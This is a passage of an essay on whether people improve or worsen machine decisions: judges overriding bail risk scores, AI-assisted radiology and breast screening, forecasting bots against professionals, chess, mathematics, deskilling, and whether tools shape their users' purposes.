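Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100. Because of the random assignment, the two groups of 100 should be much alike. A researcher can have an algorithm pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then check how many of the other 80 committed a crime after release. If 12 did, compared with 15 of the 80 people the strict judge released, the algorithm was better at choosing whom to jail.

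Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used random assignment to compare bail judges with a machine-learning program. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions. In one simulation, the program reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. In another, it reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. ("Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court.)

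The judges did worst with the riskiest defendants. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offences and to treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. A model that copied the judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did, much as Goldberg's models did better than the psychologists they copied.

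The size of the possible gain depends on what judges want. The law required these judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, but they may have had other aims. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a reanalysis by Ashesh Rambachan that made weaker assumptions about those aims and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Letting an algorithm decide the cases where such mistakes occurred was an improvement, but letting it decide every case was an improvement only under some views of how bad jail is compared with crime.

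Random assignment doesn't remove all the uncertainty either. When the judge sees facts that the algorithm lacks, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible results. It gets a single figure only by assuming that the recorded facts account for every relevant difference between the people released and the people jailed.

### Sixty-two judges

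Kleinberg's judges worked without the algorithm, so their mistakes were not overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who were shown a risk score. They used data on 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points system rated each defendant from 1 to 6 and recommended jail for those with the highest score for new crime, about 16% of defendants. The judges released 54% of the people it recommended jailing and jailed 12% of the people it recommended releasing.

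Some overrides reflect different aims rather than different predictions. A judge who dislikes jail will release more people than the algorithm recommends, even while agreeing with it about who is risky. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

Δ = M(judge) − M(algorithm at the same release rate)

M is the share of released defendants who miss a court date or are arrested again before their case ends. A judge who releases 80% of defendants is compared with a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. A positive Δ means that the judge's departures from the algorithm's ranking made the results worse.

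To estimate the algorithm's M, the researchers needed to know how often defendants below a given score would misbehave if all of them were released. They plotted each judge's misconduct rate for those defendants against the share the judge released, and extended the line to the point where a judge would release all of them. Many judges released nearly all defendants with low scores, so the researchers only had to extend the line a short way.

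Random assignment let the researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 points. Without it, they could only have placed the share between 0% and 98%, by assuming that either all or none of the people in jail would have committed misconduct if released. The judges' departures from the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, though given the margin of error, the true share could be close to zero or above 20%.

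Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, which is harder to accept. About 15.9% of released defendants misbehaved, and the researchers estimate that 14.7% would have done so if the judges had released everyone. Since the judges released 83%, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people in jail would have misbehaved if released, which would mean the judges had jailed the safer defendants. But a small error in the 14.7% produces a much larger error in the 9%. The 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, so the true figure for people in jail could be anywhere from zero to about 20%.

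The comparison with the algorithm is more secure. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that point. The result was similar when they counted only violent crime or weighted each offence by its cost to society.

### What the better judges did differently

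Judges' results in the first half of their cases correlated at 0.64 with their results in the second half, after adjusting for noise, so the differences between judges were not just luck. Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the recorded facts. Experience, gender, political party and a law degree made no clear difference, but judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

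The judges seem to have differed mainly in how they used facts that the algorithm leaves out. The researchers built models that predicted the judges' decisions from the algorithm's own inputs. The better judges outperformed the models of their own decisions, while the worse judges fell short of theirs. In terms of Goldberg's equation, both groups departed from their usual pattern, but only the better judges' departures contained more insight than noise.

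The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which did little to predict risk, and too little to official warnings, such as that the defendant had threatened a victim. After hearing a case in which another released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they also overreacted by jailing more low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct. In a survey about setting bail, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race than the better judges did, and less to mental health, drug use and the defendant's ability to pay.

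These contrasts are only suggestive, because the better group probably includes some judges who did worse than the algorithm. The researchers counted a judge as better unless there was at least a 90% chance that the judge did worse.

The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which was a video call of less than five minutes. Much of their extra information was therefore already on paper, and a revised algorithm could use some of it, such as the official warnings. Like the doctors in Dawes's examples, the better judges may be most useful for showing which facts a formula should include.

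### One judge in Wisconsin

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a result that looks very different. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) studied 1,891 first arrests. Whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment was randomised. The assessment is a score based on age and criminal history, and it came with a recommendation to release the person on a signature or require cash bail. The same judge decided cases with and without the score.

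Randomisation gets around part of the selective-labels problem. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and 750 of them would commit no crime if released on a signature. Without the score, the judge releases 600 of the 750 and imposes unnecessary bail on the other 150. With the score, the judge releases 620, so unnecessary bail falls to 130. Nobody can know the figure of 750, but it should be about the same in both groups, so it cancels out:

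fall in unnecessary bail = rise in harmless releases

The researchers can count harmless releases, so they can measure the change in unnecessary bail without knowing its level.

The judge went against the score's recommendation in about 30% of cases and agreed with it 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it. But seeing the score did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions (unnecessary bail or releases followed by a new arrest).

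No group in the trial had its cases decided by the score alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could work out what the score would have recommended in every case. The outcome was missing only for people whom the score would have released and the judge did not. The researchers calculated a range by assuming the best and then the worst about those people. Even at the end of the range most favourable to the score, following it would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail, and there was no clear difference in the number of new crimes it would have failed to prevent.

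Whether that makes the score worse overall depends on how bad each mistake is. The judge alone was clearly preferable only if one unnecessary cash bail is counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as one release that leads to a new crime. Below that ratio, the results are inconclusive. They are also interim, covering about 40% of the cases in the trial.

### How both court results can be true

The two studies held the algorithm to different standards. The Wisconsin study used the score's own threshold for cash bail, which was harsher than the judge's, while Angelova and colleagues moved the threshold until the algorithm released as many people as the judge did. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 20 of 100 defendants would commit a crime if released:

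| Who decides | People jailed | Jailed unnecessarily | Released and commit a crime | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| Score, at its own threshold | 40 | 29 | 9 | 38 |
| Score, at the judge's release rate | 20 | 13 | 13 | 26 |

The score ranks people slightly better than the judge does, so using it to jail the same number of people as the judge results in fewer mistakes. But using the score's own threshold results in ten more mistakes than the judge makes. A court in this position should keep the ranking and change the threshold.

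The studies also measured different things. The Wisconsin trial measured the effect of seeing a score, while the city study measured departures from a score that every judge saw. A judge who mostly ignores a score will decide about equally well with and without it, even if following its ranking would have been better. The tools and outcomes differed too, and the only judge in the Wisconsin trial may have been a good one.

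Research on courts suggests that risk scores have had little effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 observational studies in which jailing and reoffending both fell slightly where courts introduced such tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In Virginia, judges followed sentencing recommendations less over time, and their departures were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. Judges may also follow or ignore a score for reasons unrelated to accuracy. For example, following a score may protect them from blame if a release goes wrong, which Albright (2024) studied in Kentucky in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

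### Radiologists with something to add

Doctors often have information about a patient that scan-reading software lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested the value of this contextual information by varying whether professional radiologists saw it and whether they saw the software's predictions. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the predictions did not, on average.

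The radiologists had useful information that the software lacked, but they combined it poorly with the software's predictions. They gave those predictions too little weight and double-counted the evidence that both had used. The researchers could score the software's predictions on the same cases, so the experiment didn't need a separate group for the software alone. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless the radiologists' mistakes can be corrected, it is best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the software alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with the software's help.

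In an editorial in the journal of the radiologists' society RSNA (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol also argued for a clear separation of roles.

### The breast-screening trial

The largest hospital trial, MASAI, used software to determine how many radiologists read each mammogram. In ordinary Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, software first rated each one from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check.

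The final results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without the software. It measured interval cancers, which are those that screening misses and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. The first row of this table comes from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises:

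| Result | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do. The small fall in interval cancers may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper limit is still below the 20% increase that the trial was designed to rule out.

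The higher share of cancers found should be interpreted with caution because the two groups had different totals of known cancers. The first two rows add up to about 8.0 per 1,000 women with the software and 6.8 without it, although random assignment should have produced about the same number of cancers in both groups. Screening with the software found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, but only 0.2 fewer appeared later. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within the follow-up period. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, and others may never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses.

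The trial shows augmentation but can't establish synergy, because the software didn't read mammograms alone in any group. A retrospective study provides some indirect evidence that the radiologists contributed something. In that study, the version of the software used in the trial gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. A clinic that let the software clear every mammogram with a lower score would have missed the other 12.9%. With a newer version, it would have missed 6.5%.

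Software that marks places to look has helped in colonoscopy too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. The extra growths were mostly small, and the trial did not follow patients to see who developed cancer. A doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it again, which is much easier than checking a probability, as Agarwal's radiologists had to do when deciding how far to believe the software.

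### Language models in the clinic

Better scores on written cases don't always mean healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2025 trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients. Researchers randomly chose which officers had help from a language model in the electronic record. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the model and 2.0% of the others.

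After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial had fewer than 200 failures in total, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The reviewers found no sign that the model had harmed patients. This trial also had no group in which the model decided alone, so nobody can tell whether the officers improved its advice or made it worse.

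In tests on written cases, results vary with the task. In Goh's earlier trial, a language model barely improved doctors' diagnoses. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes another trial of 92 doctors, who decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (interval 2.7 to 10.2). They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra thought.

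The form of the advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment on radiology cases in which doctors with a language model's advice did better overall than doctors without it. But a standard answer raised accuracy by only 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses by 2.5, and either gain could be due to chance.

Doctors also override written guidelines, which are fixed rules much like a simple formula. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Jason Abaluck and others of patients with atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. It found that measurable differences in how patients would respond to treatment did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and that many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But a study by Amy Finkelstein and others found that doctors and their close relatives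 follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. That may reflect expert knowledge, since doctors have strong reasons to choose well for their own families, though it doesn't show that their choices led to better outcomes.

### Hiring and sales

An employer has the same problem as a court, because it never sees how rejected applicants would have done the job. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found in 2018 that hiring managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse hires, according to Angelova and colleagues. If managers had overridden mainly because they knew something important about an applicant, frequent overriders should have done at least as well as the rest. The comparison must be between managers with similar applicants, because a manager with weak applicants may both make more exceptions and end up with worse hires.

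Among the 62 judges, by contrast, those who overrode more often did not make clearly better or worse decisions. A high override rate is a reason to review someone's decisions, but it isn't enough to tell whether they were bad.

Sales forecasts are much easier to check. The firm soon learns how much it sold, whether or not a manager changed the forecast. (The exception is a product that sells out, because sales then understate demand.) If e is actual sales minus the model's forecast, and a is the manager's change to the forecast, the change improves accuracy when

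|e − a| < |e|, or 0 < a/e < 2

To improve a model's forecast, a manager has to move it in the right direction and by less than twice the model's error. Suppose a model predicts sales of 100 umbrellas and the shop sells 120. Any revised forecast between 100 and 140 is an improvement, but 150 is worse than the original, even though the manager was right that sales would be higher.

Under this rule, overrides are more likely to help when they respond to big, known events. If the manager knows about a promotion that will raise sales to 300, any revised forecast between 100 and 500 will help. In an ordinary week when the shop sells 102, only a revised forecast between 100 and 104 will help. A manager who adds 10 to the forecast because business feels good will make it worse, despite being right about the direction.

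A firm can limit the damage by averaging the model's forecast and the manager's. This halves every change the manager makes, so a change in the right direction now helps as long as it is less than four times the model's error. If the model forecasts 100, the manager forecasts 150 and the shop sells 120, the average is 125, which is closer than either forecast. But averaging also halves the benefit when the manager is exactly right. With the promotion, the average would be 200 when the shop sells 300. A firm could therefore average the two forecasts in ordinary weeks and let the manager overrule the model when the manager knows of a specific event that the model doesn't account for.

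### Telling good overrides from bad ones

Overrides are most likely to help when they rest on a fact that the machine lacks and that reliably predicts the outcome. A planned promotion is such a fact, and an official warning that a defendant has threatened a victim probably is too. An out-of-state address and the news about someone else's crime didn't reliably predict the outcome. Having such a fact isn't enough, as Agarwal's study of radiologists found, because a person also has to judge how much it should change the machine's estimate.

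An organisation will rarely have enough data to identify its best overriders and give only them the power to override. By Meehl's argument, more than half of a person's overrides must be right for them to improve decisions. After 100 overrides, the margin of error on the share that were right is about 10 percentage points, so a judge who was right 55 times could easily have been guessing. It takes about 400 overrides to reduce the margin to 5 points. The judges in the city study averaged about 110 each, and in more than half of those they jailed someone, so nobody saw what would have happened if that person had been released. Angelova and colleagues therefore say that their estimates are too imprecise to rate individual judges.

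Grouping overrides by reason would work better. The 62 judges overrode the formula almost 7,000 times in total. If they had recorded the fact behind each override, the court could have learned within a few years which facts were worth acting on. It could then have added those facts to the formula, leaving the judges fewer good reasons to override it.

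## Does the human contribution last as machines improve?

A person who can improve a machine's results now may add nothing once the machine gets better. In the double-counting model described earlier, synergy ends once the machine's accuracy passes an upper threshold. Chess players have worked with steadily improving machines for longer than almost anyone else, so their record is a good test of whether this happens.

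### Chess

Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated chess player, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, he played six games against Veselin Topalov in which each player could consult a chess program and a large database of past games, as History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event* describes. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess shortly before, but the match with computers ended 3–3. He thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

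Kasparov found the next stage more remarkable, in an essay that Hear Ye!'s *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) quotes. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that people could enter in any combination with other players and computers. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who had ratings of 1685 and 1398 and used three computers. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they beat teams of strong grandmasters. The standard rating formula gives a player who is D points weaker than an opponent an expected score of

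1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Without computers, Cramton could expect about one point in 200 games against a grandmaster rated 2600. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with machines mattered more than strength at chess. The winners could have been lucky in this one tournament, but their own skill at chess can't easily explain the result.

The best place to look for a human contribution today is correspondence chess, where players may use any software and can think about a move for days. Large winning margins were possible in the 1960s, when Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. The 34th final began in December 2024, and by the summer of 2026 players had finished 54% of the games. Every finished game was a draw, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026).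 Wins often take longer than draws, so some of the unfinished games may still have a winner.

If some players' own ideas were much better or worse than their engines' moves, those players should be winning or losing accordingly, but neither is happening. Some players still think they contribute. In a forum discussion, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, one argues that an engine plays little better after ten hours than after ten minutes, while a person can improve with the extra time. That may be true, but a slightly better move doesn't change the result if the opponent's engine can still hold the draw. Organisers of engine matches avoid this problem by starting games from unbalanced positions, as The Spectator explains, and the correspondence federation has begun to try something similar. Those games might reveal a human contribution that can't be seen in the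 results of ordinary games.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is at an earlier stage, because machines have only recently caught up with the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten leading bots, which are programs that look up news and submit probabilities on their own. In the spring of 2026 the two teams answered 99 of the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

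100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. A negative score means that the professionals did better. The last row comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Contest | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
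| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero |

If the professionals gave an 80% chance to what happened, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 65%, and −1.25 means they gave it 79%. The remaining gap is too small to distinguish from chance. The best individuals are still people, though their lead is shrinking. Professionals would have taken nine of the top ten places in spring, but only six in summer, including the first four.

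In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. One system, from the firm Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

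Contests in which people and bots forecast at the same time avoid that problem and also suggest rough parity. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots were first, fourth and fifth in the Metaculus Cup on 20 August 2026. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

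A person can still improve the forecasts of an equally accurate machine, but a fairly small improvement in the machine can end that contribution. By the formula given earlier, averaging two equally accurate forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 cuts squared error by 10%. If the machine's typical error then falls by a tenth, the best weighted average has a squared error less than 3% below the machine's own. If it falls by a fifth, the best average gives the person's forecast no weight.

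The available tests suggest that human forecasts do still help, though most of them used machines weaker than today's best. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They measured its Brier score, which is the average squared error of its probabilities. On 76 questions from prediction markets, the results were:

| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
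|---|---|
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| AI system without the market price | 0.085 |
| AI system given the market price | 0.075 |

The machine was more accurate than the crowd, but adding the crowd's judgement still cut the machine's error by about 12%. On 1,610 harder questions, the market did better than the machine (0.111 against 0.126, where lower is better), and combining the two did better than either alone.

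Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, obtained a smaller gain using small models with no access to news. Their 4,974 questions came mostly from markets and forecasting crowds. The best model's error was 25% higher than the existing forecasts' error, yet a weighted mixture of the models and those forecasts reduced the error by 3.35%. When the model saw the existing forecast first, the benefit of combining them fell by about half. An organisation combining people with machines should therefore probably collect their forecasts separately.

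A June 2026 preprint from a little-known group, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, is more favourable to people. It finds that language models add almost no information to the price in a busy market, while superforecasters add at least ten times as much. But it used only one round of superforecasts, and a model that adds little to a market price might still forecast as well as a person.

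None of these tests combined the best bots of late 2026 with the professionals they now match. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, so a person might help such a bot more than another bot would. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. For most questions, an improvement of a few per cent wouldn't justify the time and money.

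### Mathematics

Mathematics changed even faster. In June 2026 the best AI system solved six of the ten unpublished problems in a test called First Proof and fell short of top mathematicians (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). In November a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found while working with the company's model Claude, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out, and it was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis.

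People chose the problem. Riemann posed it, and later mathematicians worked out how many other results depended on it, which is why people wanted a proof. This is close to the division of labour Licklider proposed in 1960, in which people set the goals and judge the results. But nobody measured synergy by having Claude and the mathematician each attempt the proof alone, so how much each contributed is unknown.

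Checking has partly passed to machines. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a version of the general result in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended. Lean's ordinary subtraction for natural numbers gives 2 − 3 = 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. A person who forgets this can state a different theorem from the one they intended, and Lean will correctly verify a proof of it.

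Explaining a proof is harder to hand over entirely to machines. A verified proof establishes that a theorem is true, but other mathematicians also want to know which idea made it work and where else they could use it. A language model can write an explanation, often a good one, but only readers can report whether it gave them that understanding.

### Tasks that are hard to check

The jobs left to people in mathematics are ones that no program can score reliably. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and its performance on tasks with easily checked answers. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but note that most tests of whether it can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked answers. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, expert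 reviewers rejected the papers.

One reason for such a gap is that a reliable check turns a small chance of success on each attempt into a large chance over many attempts. If a program finds a correct proof in 5% of attempts and Lean can verify it, 100 independent attempts have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one verified proof. If a program writes a good research plan in 5% of attempts and nothing can identify the good ones, a plan picked at random from 100 still has only a 5% chance of being good. Checks also help in training, because developers can use them to reward a model automatically for correct answers. On open-ended tasks, a person with good judgement can act as the check, and becomes more valuable as the machine produces more candidates.

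The opposing view is that the gap will close. De Neufville doubted that language models could produce insights near the limits of human knowledge until they began to solve important open problems in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly everyone had underestimated it, superforecasters most of all. That is a reason to distrust confident claims about what machines won't do, though faster progress on tests with known answers could continue without closing the gap.

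The two sides disagree mainly about whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that are hard to check. Forecasting is some evidence that they do, since it requires judgement about unique events, but forecasts are eventually scored. Alexander names as the next challenge conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. These are harder to check because only one of the possible election results will happen. The rejected papers are direct evidence for Kapoor and colleagues' side, but they are early results, and reviewers also reject many papers by people. Repeating the test with newer models, as Kapoor and colleagues plan to do, would show whether the gap is growing.

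### Mistakes a person would catch

People may also remain useful on easy tasks if machines fail in ways that people don't. Kelly and colleagues' exam has 544 short questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers chose questions that at least one model had got wrong and that at least three of four people could answer in the original version.

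The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. To pass a group, a model had to answer all four variants correctly on each of four attempts. The five averaged 85.8% by that standard, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Across 18 models, about three-quarters of wrong answers came from misreading images, such as miscounting overlapping keys on a ring. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question, such as a well-known riddle, and missed the detail that had changed.

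Individual people were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions, so the best models make fewer mistakes than a typical person even on those. But people and models make different mistakes. On a larger set of candidate questions, people did worst at mathematics and reasoning and best at reading images, while the models did the reverse. When a question asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty.

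If a person and Astra each answered the same 1,000 such questions, with the person getting 92 wrong and Astra 22, and their errors were unrelated, they would disagree about 110 times. Astra would be right in about 90 of those cases. A person who always overrode Astra would raise the number of errors from 22 to 92, but one who carefully rechecked the disagreements could catch about 20 of Astra's 22 errors. Asking Astra again would be much less useful. Its chance of getting a question right at least once rose only from 97.8% to 97.9% with four tries, because it mostly fails the same questions every time.

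This contribution is shrinking as well. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed 49.7% of the groups, and version 5.2 passed 73.7%. As errors become rarer, people also have to check more correct answers to find each one, and they may stop looking carefully.

### When the person gets worse

The human contribution depends on how the person compares with the machine, so it shrinks if the person loses skill, just as it does if the machine improves. In the forecasting example, the person's forecast should get no weight once the machine's typical error is a fifth smaller than the person's. The same would be true if the machine stayed the same and the person's typical error grew by a quarter.

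The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced software at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth (adenoma) fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the fall was not due to beginners failing to learn.

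The study can't establish that the software caused the fall. It compared two periods and had no control group of similar clinics without the software. The doctors were also busier afterwards, with 1,382 examinations in total, and tired doctors may miss more. Even with the software, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. Since randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection, something else probably changed too, such as the workload or the mix of patients. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, although doctors could quickly get used to waiting for the software's prompts.

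People who start out with a machine may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those who couldn't, and they didn't finish significantly faster. The participants learned one library in one session, so the study doesn't show what happens over a career. But programmers who can't explain how their code works will find it hard to notice an assistant's mistakes.

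How well people perform without the machine seems to depend a good deal on how they have used it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave a chatbot to students practising mathematics at a Turkish high school. It raised their practice scores by 48%, but in an exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints prepared with teachers, instead of answers, raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the drop in exam scores. Professional Go players, who study a program's moves and then have to play without it, seem to have improved.

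A clinic could apply the same idea by having its doctors do some examinations without the software and comparing their detection rates over time. Those patients might lose some of the software's benefit, so the clinic would need to decide how much of that loss to accept in order to keep doctors who can work alone and catch the software's mistakes.

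## Do tools shape their users' purposes or merely serve them?

A person who works with a machine for years may lose some skills and may also come to want different things. Suppose a bookseller wants to run a shop the neighbourhood loves, and buys software that reports the sales from each shelf every morning. Ten years later, the bookseller may care mostly about sales per shelf. The software has succeeded by that measure, though it may have failed by the original one. So it is hard to say whether a tool serves its users' purposes without knowing whether it has changed those purposes.

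Many people would say that tools can't shape their users' purposes, because a tool just does what its user wants done. Philosophers call this view the value-neutrality thesis. It holds both that tools carry no values of their own and that they only serve the ends their users bring. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, because something that contains no values can still change what a person wants, as a blow to the head can.

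### The case for neutrality

The fullest defence comes from the philosopher Joseph Pitt, who in 2014 used the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill" in the title of an essay. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, sets out Pitt's reasoning in order to dispute it. In its strongest form, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A value is a person's endorsement of some state of affairs, which moves that person to act.
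2. An object contains a value, in any sense worth arguing about, only if someone could find the value by examining the object.
3. Examining an object reveals its materials, size and shape, but no endorsement.
4. So values belong to the people who make and use objects, and the objects themselves have none.

The same tool can also serve opposite ends. One person might use a knife to commit murder and another to peel an orange for someone who is starving. Pitt's own example is the football stadium at Virginia Tech, where he taught. The university's president may see prestige in it, the players a route to a professional career, and the students everything they like about the university. It is therefore hard to say whose value the stadium would contain, if it contained one.

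Pitt accepts that people's values influence what they build. Suppose engineers have a proven way to cast concrete ceilings, and someone proposes a much cheaper one. The engineers must decide how sure they need to be that the cheaper method is safe. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence alone can't settle this, because the answer depends on how bad a collapse would be compared with wasted money. Pitt agrees, but he thinks the point is trivial because all human decisions involve values.

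### Can a value be part of a thing?

Miller replies that Pitt's definition of a value rules out values in objects from the start, since a ceiling obviously can't endorse anything. People can also value something without being moved to act, as when someone admires the beauty of mathematics but has no wish to do any. Miller prefers to define a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. By that definition, an object might contain a value.

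Miller proposes that an object embodies a value if its function is value-laden, the function requires certain physical features, and those features have no other reasonable justification. The last condition is the difficult one. Some city benches have high bars between the seats, which prevent homeless people from lying down but can also help an elderly person stand up. The furnaces in the Nazi death camps, which the philosopher Eric Katz analysed, are a much clearer case because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for their design. They had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and no way to keep one person's ashes apart from another's.

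Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, thinks the weak point in Pitt's argument is his conception of an object. Pitt looks at a road bridge, sees bricks, stones and pavement, and asks where the values are. But a purely physical description of a car wouldn't show whether it was broken, because function is not a concept in physics. To describe something as a car, you have to mention its function, and usually somebody's intention too.

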